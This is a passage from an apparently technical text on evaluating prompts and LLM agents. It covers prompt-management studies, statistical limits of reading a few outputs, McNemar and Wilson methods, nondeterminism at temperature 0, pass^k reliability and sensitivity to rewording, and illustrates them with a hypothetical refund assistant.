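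Prompts stored separately from code seem to have had little checking either. In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) studied 92 collections of prompts without program code, created between December 2021 and December 2023. Twenty of the collections held prompts for applications, and a spelling checker found errors in 96.7% of those prompts. Some of the "errors" were probably names or technical terms, and the prompts had a median length of 475 words, so each had many chances to contain one. Still, few of these projects seem to have used a spelling check, which is one of the simplest automated checks.

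More recently, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code) and captured the first request each release sent to its main model. They studied what they call the instruction stack, which includes the system prompt and all the other instructions and tool descriptions that the agent adds to the user's words.

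The stack changed in 29% of updates, and for each agent, between five and ten updates accounted for half of all the edited text. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for finding the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored the descriptions. Users generally can't see these changes in the program, so an update can substantially change an agent's instructions without their knowing.

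The researchers looked for the reasons behind 496 changes to the other four agents' instructions, but couldn't do the same for Claude Code because its source is private. Developers gave some reason for 90% of the changes, but they explained why the instructions themselves had changed in only 48%. In another 42%, they explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. Most of the changes went through a pull request, a proposal that other developers can discuss before accepting it. Developers gave no reason for 7% of these changes, compared with 38% of those made without a pull request.

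The rise from 21.9% to 48% may reflect differences between the studies rather than progress since 2024. Tafreshipour and colleagues read only commit messages, while Paixão and colleagues also read pull requests, reviews and linked discussions, where developers have more room to explain themselves. Large teams working on well-known products may also keep better records than the average project.

### How one team would appear in each study

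Suppose the refund shop has 200 automated tests for its date function, its template slots and the code that reads replies. It also keeps 20 customer requests in a file, and once a month the developer runs them through the assistant and reads the answers.

If the shop's code were public, Dai and colleagues would record that it has conventional tests and probably an evaluation. The developer could truthfully tell LangChain that the shop runs offline evaluations, and tell Pan and colleagues that it relies on human checking. Hasan and colleagues would find that none of its 200 tests targets the prompt. The instruction that emptied the "clause" field would still have reached customers if the developer had added it the day after a monthly run.

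How often teams run their evaluations and whether a bad result stops a release therefore matter at least as much as whether they have evaluations at all. None of these studies measured either. A team that evaluates its prompt every month but releases changes every day may eventually detect a regression, but only after customers have encountered it.

The best-supported estimate is that about half of the teams building serious agents have some kind of evaluation suite. LangChain's 52.4% and Dai and colleagues' 49.7% come from methods with different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for this estimate, though it may be partly luck. Public code may understate the share, because a company can publish an agent and keep its test inputs private, for instance if they contain customers' messages. LangChain's figure may be too high because of who answers its surveys, and it is a year old.

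The share of teams that automatically test their prompts after every edit must be lower than the share with any evaluation suite, since many suites depend on people reading the outputs or run only occasionally. The share is probably lower still across all prompt programs, because the surveys reached people who attend events about agents or follow a company that sells agent tools, and the repository studies mostly selected popular or actively maintained projects. The people Reiter describes, who can't program and are happy with limited testing, would rarely appear in these samples.

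## What reading a handful of outputs can reveal

Many developers judge a prompt by reading a few replies. Doing so will almost always reveal a fault that affects half of all requests, but it will usually miss one that affects one request in a hundred, and it can hardly ever show that a new prompt is slightly worse than the old one.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of requests, and a developer reads the replies to n requests picked independently and at random. Each reply has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − p)^n. A fault that affects 10% of requests escapes five readings 59% of the time, because 0.9^5 is 0.59. The table gives the chance of seeing no failure at all:

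| Share of requests affected | 5 replies | 20 replies | 50 replies | 300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 74% |

One of Liang and colleagues' interviewees tried about four examples by hand. Four random examples would miss a fault that affects one output in twenty 81% of the time, while 50 would miss it 8% of the time.

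If a fault appears in 1% of responses, an assistant that answers 10,000 requests a month will produce it about 100 times. That is tolerable if the fault is a clumsy apology, but probably not if it is a wrongly refused refund.

The formula also holds only if the reader recognises every fault. If a reader notices an empty "clause" field only half the time, a fault that affects 10% of replies is as hard to find as an always-noticed fault that affects 5%, and a reader who checks five replies will miss it 77% of the time.

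### What a clean result rules out

A developer can read 20 replies without finding a failure even if the prompt fails one customer in eight. The usual way to estimate how high the true failure rate could be is to find the rate p at which n replies would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% for 20 replies and 1% for 300.

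Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of replies. It works well for 20 replies (15%) and 300 replies (1%), but for five it gives 60%, while the exact figure is 45%.

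Finding a failure proves that the fault exists but gives little information about how common it is. One failure in five replies is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

When some cases pass and others fail, people often report a pass rate with error bars. The standard 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. Miller (2024) recommends these error bars in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

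In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the standard confidence interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, is unsuitable for evaluation suites with fewer than a few hundred cases. If a prompt passes all 20 of 20 cases, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the prompt never fails. If it passes 18, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, although a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both kinds of error on a real benchmark of 20 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. The 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20, and 70% to 97% for 18.

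In simulations with 100 cases, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, a shortfall few developers would notice. The problem is worst when the set is very small or nearly every case passes, and both are often true of a prompt that is about to be released. Wilson intervals are easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the standard formula on small sets.

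### Comparing two prompts

After editing a prompt, a developer usually wants to know whether the new version is worse. Suppose the old prompt produces acceptable outputs for 90% of requests and the new one for 87%. By convention, a test should detect a fall of this size 80% of the time, and should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none.

If the developer tries each prompt on its own random sample, the number of cases needed per prompt is roughly

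n = 7.85 × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / 0.03²

which comes to about 1,770. The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates: it is (1.96 + 0.84)². Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fall half as large needs about four times as many cases. With 50 cases per prompt, the developer could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 68%.

Running both prompts on the same cases is cheaper. An awkward request tends to be awkward for both prompts, so its difficulty largely cancels out, and only the cases whose result changes carry information. If 5% of cases change, a three-point fall means that 4% break and 1% start working. The number needed is then

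n = 7.85 × [0.05 − 0.03²] / 0.03²

or about 430. The saving shrinks as more cases change. If 10% change, the developer needs about 860 cases, and if 20% change, about 1,740, so that almost nothing is left of the advantage.

Miller gives a more general version of the paired formula, which also covers scores between 0 and 1. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The median comparison would have needed 2.15 times as many questions with separate samples as with shared ones.

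The assumption that only 5% of cases change is optimistic. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five kinds of task, then compared results on the same test cases before and after. Between 6% and 35% of the results changed, depending on the task and the model. On one task, deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law, a revised prompt fixed seven of the 49 test cases and broke six others, so the total number correct rose by only one. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since results also changed when Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt.

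McNemar's test is the standard way to judge such changes. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of the refund assistant's prompt on the same 100 requests. Eight that used to pass now fail, and one that used to fail now passes. The test leaves out the other 91 because their results didn't change. If the edit had made no overall difference, each of the nine changed results would have been as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible outcomes, and 20 of them are at least as lopsided as eight to one. The p-value is 20/512, or 0.039, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and so counts as evidence that the new prompt is worse.

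The totals alone would have been less informative. If the old prompt passed 90 of the requests, the new one passed 83. Those scores would give a p-value of about 0.15 if they came from two separate samples. The same net loss of seven could also have come from ten cases breaking and three being repaired, for which McNemar's test gives 0.092. A developer therefore needs to keep each case's result as well as the overall score.

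This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.021 here. The choice of version can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Kotawala found two models whose scores on 10,042 shared questions differed by 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 on one version of the test and 0.054 on the exact version. That difference would be a poor reason to release a prompt. A developer who tests 20 harmless edits at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm.

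The exact test can't reach the threshold when few cases change. If five cases break and none is repaired, the p-value is 0.0625. Those five are still worth investigating, because a developer can often find and fix the cause of a broken case without knowing whether the new prompt is worse overall, which is what the test assesses. If the "clause" field is empty because the new prompt includes an instruction not to quote clauses, one example is enough to justify changing that instruction.

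### Where the cases come from

These calculations assume that the cases are a random sample of what users will send, that nobody has used them to improve the prompt, and that they are unrelated to each other. Developers' test cases often meet none of these conditions.

Developers who make up their own inputs test only the requests they can imagine. The refund shop's developer types short, clear questions about one kettle, while a real customer may write three angry paragraphs about two orders and a missing parcel. After twenty clean replies to invented requests, the developer can put the failure rate below 14% for similar requests, but not for the ones customers will send.

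Choosing cases deliberately is nevertheless a good way to find faults. Suppose the empty "clause" field appears whenever the assistant approves a refund for damaged goods, and such requests make up 5% of the total. A random sample of twenty requests has a 36% chance of including none of them, but a developer who tries one of each kind will find the fault immediately. The pass rate on such a set is a poor estimate of the pass rate in use, because awkward requests make up a much larger share of the set than of the requests customers send. A shop could keep both a set of chosen cases for finding faults and a random sample of real requests for estimating how common faults are.

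Tuning a prompt on the test cases causes a different error. The refund developer added rules until the kettle, blender and toaster requests all came out right. The prompt is then almost guaranteed to pass on those three requests, so the passes are little evidence that it will handle a fourth correctly.

When a developer tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best score, that score can overstate how reliable the prompt is. If ten prompts each handle 90% of requests correctly, with independent mistakes, and the developer tests each on 20 cases, there is a 73% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

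When a developer scores M equally good prompts on the same k cases and picks the winner, the winner's score is too high by roughly σ√(2 ln M / k), according to *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026). Here σ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.3 for a 90% pass rate. With 64 prompts, 64 cases and that pass rate, the score is about 11 percentage points too high.

That is close to a worst case. When Li and Long tried 64 prompts for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the winner's score was too high by only 2.3 points on average with one model and 2.8 with another, because the prompts tended to fail on the same questions and some really were better than others. In one selection out of 20, though, the error was about seven points or more. They also chose a prompt in three rounds, using the same 64 questions each time to settle one part of it,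 much as a developer does in prompt iteration. The average error grew from 0.4 points after the first round to 1.5 after the third with one model, and from 1.1 to 1.9 with the other.

Testing the finished prompt on held-out cases, which nobody used to write or choose it, removes this error. Gains usually shrink on these cases but don't disappear. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the revised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose them and 5.2 on held-out ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that scored prompts on 24 tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, the winning prompt raised the agent's average score from 0.70 to 0.78, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

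Sometimes a gain seen on a few outputs disappears entirely on new ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports prompt searches that produced gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but those gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations. One apparent gain of 5.2 points came from eight wins against three losses (p = 0.23). A small set can also hide a difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 out of 24 development cases right but differed by ten cases on a held-out set of 120.

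A held-out set loses its value if the developer keeps reading its failures and editing the prompt to fix them. Mitra and Mahmud tested an extreme version of this by showing the test cases to the model that revised the prompts. Accuracy on those cases was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the model did not see them. The clinical-notes study avoided the problem by measuring the original prompt on the held-out consultations before the search began, and the final candidate once at the end. Few developers will be this strict, but they could at least collect fresh requests before a major release.

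The third problem is that test cases may be related. An assistant that mishandles one request about a late kettle will probably mishandle nine others that differ only in their dates, so the ten requests are not independent trials. Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across random selections was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time.

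Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. For the maths problems ρ was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The loss was much smaller for programming tasks from real software projects, which Qiu also studied. There ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Miller recommends error bars that account for such groups, and found that on a test with many questions about each passage of text, they could be three times as wide as error bars that ignore the groups.

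Most developers also run each case only once, so their results depend on random variation in the replies as well as on which cases they chose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of noise. Running the same cases again can average out the variation in replies, but not the effect of which cases were chosen.

### When a few replies are enough

A quick look is still useful early in development, when the question is often whether a prompt works at all and the answer may be obvious. If half the replies aren't valid JSON, reading five will almost certainly turn up at least one that is invalid.

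Small sets can also reveal large changes. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, used sets of 30 cases, which were plenty to show one prompt's passes falling from 26 to 9. On an instruction-following task, one of Mitra and Mahmud's revised prompts fixed 12 of 42 held-out cases and broke two (McNemar's test, p = 0.013), so 42 cases were enough to show an improvement.

Reading is most useful for discovering what kinds of failure exist. Twenty random replies have an 88% chance of including a given fault that affects 10% of requests. If there are five such faults, occurring independently, the developer will usually find four or five, though the chance of finding all five is only 52%. That is a lot to learn from perhaps ten minutes' work, and it is consistent with the EvalGen user's advice that everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

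Code can count some kinds of fault once a person has noticed an example. After the refund developer notices one empty "clause" field, a line of code can look for others in 300 replies to randomly chosen requests. If it finds none after the developer corrects the prompt, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of requests.

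## Different outputs from the same prompt and input

The refund assistant can approve a request and an hour later refuse an identical one, with the same prompt, policy and model snapshot. One cause is that the model is designed to pick tokens partly at random. Another is rounding error in the model's arithmetic, which varies with how busy the server is.

### Chance in picking tokens

Most tokens in a reply are close to certain, but one uncertain token early on can determine the rest. Suppose that, for a borderline request, the model gives the token "approve" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%. The assistant will refuse about four times in ten, and once it has written "refuse" in the decision field, it will go on to justify the refusal in its message.

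A temperature of 0 would make the software pick "approve" every time, but several current models no longer support the setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it without an error but ignores it, according to the documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model's output is no longer random.

### Why replies vary at temperature 0

Computers store most numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

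A model computes its token scores by adding up very long lists of numbers, so something must be changing the order of addition from one run to the next. The calculations that produce a reply hardly ever add numbers in the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's parallel cores finish, though this is a popular explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects it, reporting a test that multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time.

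The main cause is batching, in which a server processes requests together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and therefore the token scores. The change is usually far too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest, and the model then continues from different text.

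The server would always give the same replies to the same batch of requests, but a developer sends only one of the requests in a batch and can't see or control the others.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with the date of Feynman's birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

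The remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's three operations that add up long lists (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they split a sum the same way for any batch size. For attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens, this meant fixing the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. With these changes, all 1,000 replies were identical.

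Making replies repeatable slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *GYROval* (2026) reports that such options reduce throughput by roughly 33%, and that companies selling access to models over the internet do not guarantee repeatable replies. A team can therefore use this remedy if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even on the team's own servers, a new chip or software version can change the results.

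### How much the variation matters

Atil and colleagues made some of the early measurements in 2024. According to *M-GATE* (2026), they found that accuracy varied by a few percentage points across repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. The variation was largest for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, so an early difference between runs has more room to grow.

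The wording of outputs varies more than their accuracy. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests to two older models at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

Much of this variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. Every version was correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments. Likewise, it shouldn't matter to the refund shop whether a message begins "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately", as long as the decision stays the same.

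Making the model's output repeatable can also hide a problem. If "refuse" is the right decision for the borderline request, the assistant gets it right 40% of the time with ordinary sampling, and a few repeated runs will show the developer that its decision varies. At temperature 0 it is wrong every time, so it looks stable. Miller, quoted in *GYROval*, makes the related point that lowering the temperature may only move the variation from between runs to between questions, where rerunning can't average it out.

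### How small differences grow in agents

An agent takes many steps, and the result of each becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the refund assistant can look up orders and issue payments itself, and a customer who has bought two kettles wants a refund for one of them. In one run, the agent searches by order number and finds the right order. In another, it searches by name, picks the first kettle in the list, checks the deadline for that order and refunds the wrong kettle. Every step after it picked the order may be sensible for that order.

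If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 20%. Real agents can do better than this by noticing and correcting their mistakes.

Models often recover badly when a tool call fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order, and checked the final state of the company's records. On average across 14 models, tool use was the main problem in about 80% of failures. These problems included not recovering from an error message or a failed search, and sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked.

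### Measuring repeated success

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the task's pass^k is p^k, and the pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of these values. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls.

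Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, there are two common formulas:

- the combinatorial estimate, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n
- the plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k

The combinatorial and plug-in estimates of the probability that all k runs succeed can differ greatly. If a task succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 and k is 8, the combinatorial estimate is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

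The combinatorial formula counts the possible sets of eight runs from the ten. Only one of the 45 sets leaves out both failures. The plug-in formula treats 80% as the true success rate and calculates the chance of eight successes in eight new runs.

The plug-in estimate is too high on average, as both *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) show. Suppose the true success rate is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%. Nine successes in ten runs give a plug-in estimate of 43% and seven give 6%, so the lucky result raises the average by more than the unlucky one lowers it. Over many sets of ten runs, the plug-in estimate averages 28.7%, while the combinatorial estimate averages the true 16.8%.

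Even so, 2.2% is an unreliable estimate for this one task. With ten runs and k = 8, the combinatorial formula can give only four values: 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and 0% for fewer. The high and low values balance out when averaged over hundreds of tasks, but the estimate for a single task can be far off. The two formulas give closer results with more runs. For 80 successes in 100 runs, the combinatorial formula gives 15.6% and the other gives 16.8%.

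Li, Ko and colleagues chose the plug-in formula because the combinatorial one gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. They ran each task 20 times and reported pass^20. The plug-in estimate for GPT-5.4 was 30.6%. The combinatorial estimate would be 25.2%, because the model passed 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs. Published pass^k figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

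### Two ways to average 80%

An assistant that succeeds on 80% of runs has a pass^8 of 17% if it has an 80% chance of succeeding on every request, but a pass^8 of 80% if it always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest.

Both versions give the same number of customers a wrong answer. If eight different customers write in with randomly chosen requests, the chance that all eight get a correct reply is 17% with either version. The shop can use the average success rate to estimate how many complaints to expect, and pass^k to judge whether the same request would be treated the same way again.

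Faults are easier to find when the same requests fail every time. Running each test case once will then identify every case in the set that fails, and the developer can correct the prompt or send such requests to a person. If every request instead fails one time in five, a single run of any given request will usually miss the problem. Two customers with identical claims may also get different decisions, which is hard to defend to the one treated less favourably.

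Results from Li, Ko and colleagues include pairs of models with similar averages and very different patterns:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks passed on some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

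Kimi-K3 completed nearly every task at least once but completed very few reliably. It would suit work where a program can check each attempt and try again, such as writing code that has to pass a test. A payment to the wrong customer is hard to take back, so GPT-6 Astra would be the safer choice for issuing refunds, provided the shop knew which requests not to give it.

Some of this variation came from another model, which played the customer and phrased its replies differently from run to run. The table therefore shows how well each agent handled slightly different conversations about the same problem, which is closer to what a shop would face than 20 copies of one conversation.

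### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

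Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers measured three kinds of consistency:

- Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.
- Trajectory consistency compares the actions the agent took in different runs, both how often it used each type and in what order.
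- Resource consistency falls as the cost, time or number of calls varies more between runs.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured robustness, which they calculated as accuracy under changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. Most agents scored well when tools failed at random 20% of the time, and when the researchers renamed data fields or changed date formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced accuracy more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost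 a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at telling which tasks they had failed.

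Part of the gap comes from how the score works. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores could hardly rise. Outcome consistency also doesn't reward success. An agent whose success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80% scores 0.36 before and after, and one that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure reliability separately from capability. Their result shows that newer agents' failures are not much easier to predict than older agents' failures, but it doesn't show that newer agents fail as often.

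### Results on newer models

Later studies are more encouraging about easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models six times on each of 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8%, and its pass^4, the chance of answering a question correctly in all of four runs, was 97.5%, so it nearly always failed on the same few questions. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 74.8% and had a pass^4 of 60.9%.

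These questions are harder for models than they look, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and counted how often a model got all four right on four runs each. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest came from questions it failed only sometimes.

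Letting a model reason for longer can help. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the same measure rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort, but the extra effort made almost no difference for two of Google's models.

Some longer tasks show a similar gap between strong and weak models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 467 tasks that involve chains of dependent requests to other software. When models had to succeed on all five runs instead of one, the leading models' success rate fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26.3. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had models diagnose each of a set of computer system faults three times. Moving from OpenAI's Luna to its stronger Sol model raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but cut the share solved on some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one agent's score ranged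 from 62% to 76% between runs, so a developer who ran each version of a prompt once could easily have picked the worse one.

On harder tasks, there is still a large gap between how often a model succeeds once and how often it succeeds every time. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs, was 44%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 44% and 13%. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times, though that study had only 17 tasks.

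The strongest models now seem to give highly repeatable outputs on tasks they have largely mastered, but still erratic ones on tasks at the edge of their ability. A developer can't tell from a published benchmark which kind of task a prompt program performs. Running 20 stored requests five times each would give the refund shop a rough idea.

### Repeatable mistakes

An agent can give the same wrong answer every time. Under the outcome consistency measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an agent that fails all five runs of a task gets the same perfect score as one that passes all five. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never succeeded on all three attempts at any task in one group, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt.

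Agreement between different models does not prove that an answer is correct either. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models got one question about the positions of objects wrong at least once, and 78 of the 108 runs on that question failed. A developer who took the majority answer from several models would probably have been wrong.

Suppose the refund assistant always counts the 30 days from the order date, while clause 4.2 of the policy counts from delivery. In a hundred runs, it will refuse the customer whose kettle arrived 28 days ago every time, with a valid clause number and a polite message. Rerunning the request will never expose the mistake, so the developer has to compare the decision with the policy.

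## Rewording a prompt or an input without changing its meaning

Two customers ask to return kettles that arrived on the same day. One writes "Can I still send my kettle back?" and the other "is it too late to return the kettle". They should get the same decision, but the refund assistant may approve one and refuse the other, and may do so on every rerun. The developer can also change its decisions unintentionally by tidying up the prompt.

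The developer can test the prompt's wording before release, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. Customers choose their own words, so the assistant must also handle typos, dictated messages and irrelevant details that the developer never saw.

### How researchers measure prompt sensitivity

Researchers write several versions of a prompt or question that mean the same thing, run them all on the same cases and compare the results. Suppose the refund developer has four ways of stating the 30-day rule:

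- A: "Never promise a refund after 30 days."
- B: "Do not promise refunds once 30 days have passed."
- C: "After 30 days, you must not promise a refund."
- D: "Promising a refund after 30 days is forbidden."

The developer runs each version on five stored requests and gets these results:

| Request | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, five days late | right | right | right | right |
| Cracked blender | right | right | right | right |
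| Toaster bought 40 days ago | right | wrong | right | right |
| Two orders, one of them late | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Missing parcel | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | **80%** | **80%** | **60%** | **80%** |

Studies summarise such a table in several ways:

- The spread is the best version's score minus the worst version's, which is 20 points here. Some studies report the standard deviation across versions instead.
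- The worst case can mean the lowest score of any version (60%) or the share of requests that come out right with every version (40%).
- The flip rate is the share of requests whose result changes between versions (60%). Some researchers count only requests that the original wording got right. Version A got four right, and two of those fail with another version, so this rate is 50%.

Versions A and B have the same score, although B breaks the toaster request and repairs the one about two orders. As with other edits, breakages and repairs can cancel out in the score. A rewording that breaks 12% of cases and repairs 10% changes 22% of the results but lowers the score by only two points.

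*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also calculates how much of the variation in results comes from wording. If the model answers a share q of a request's versions correctly, wording contributes q(1 − q) to the variance for that request. The average over the five requests is 0.1375. The variance of all 20 results is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, so wording accounts for 73% of it, and the rest comes from some requests being harder than others. A very accurate model can still have a high percentage, because the percentage is a share of the total variation, however small that total is.

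Flip rates need a control, because results vary even when the wording stays the same. If the assistant gets a request right 90% of the time, four runs of the same version will give mixed results 34% of the time. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored identical questions twice on five small open-weight models and found that 7.5% of the results changed even with random sampling turned off. Flip rates also rise with the number of versions compared, so a fair control runs a single version that many times.

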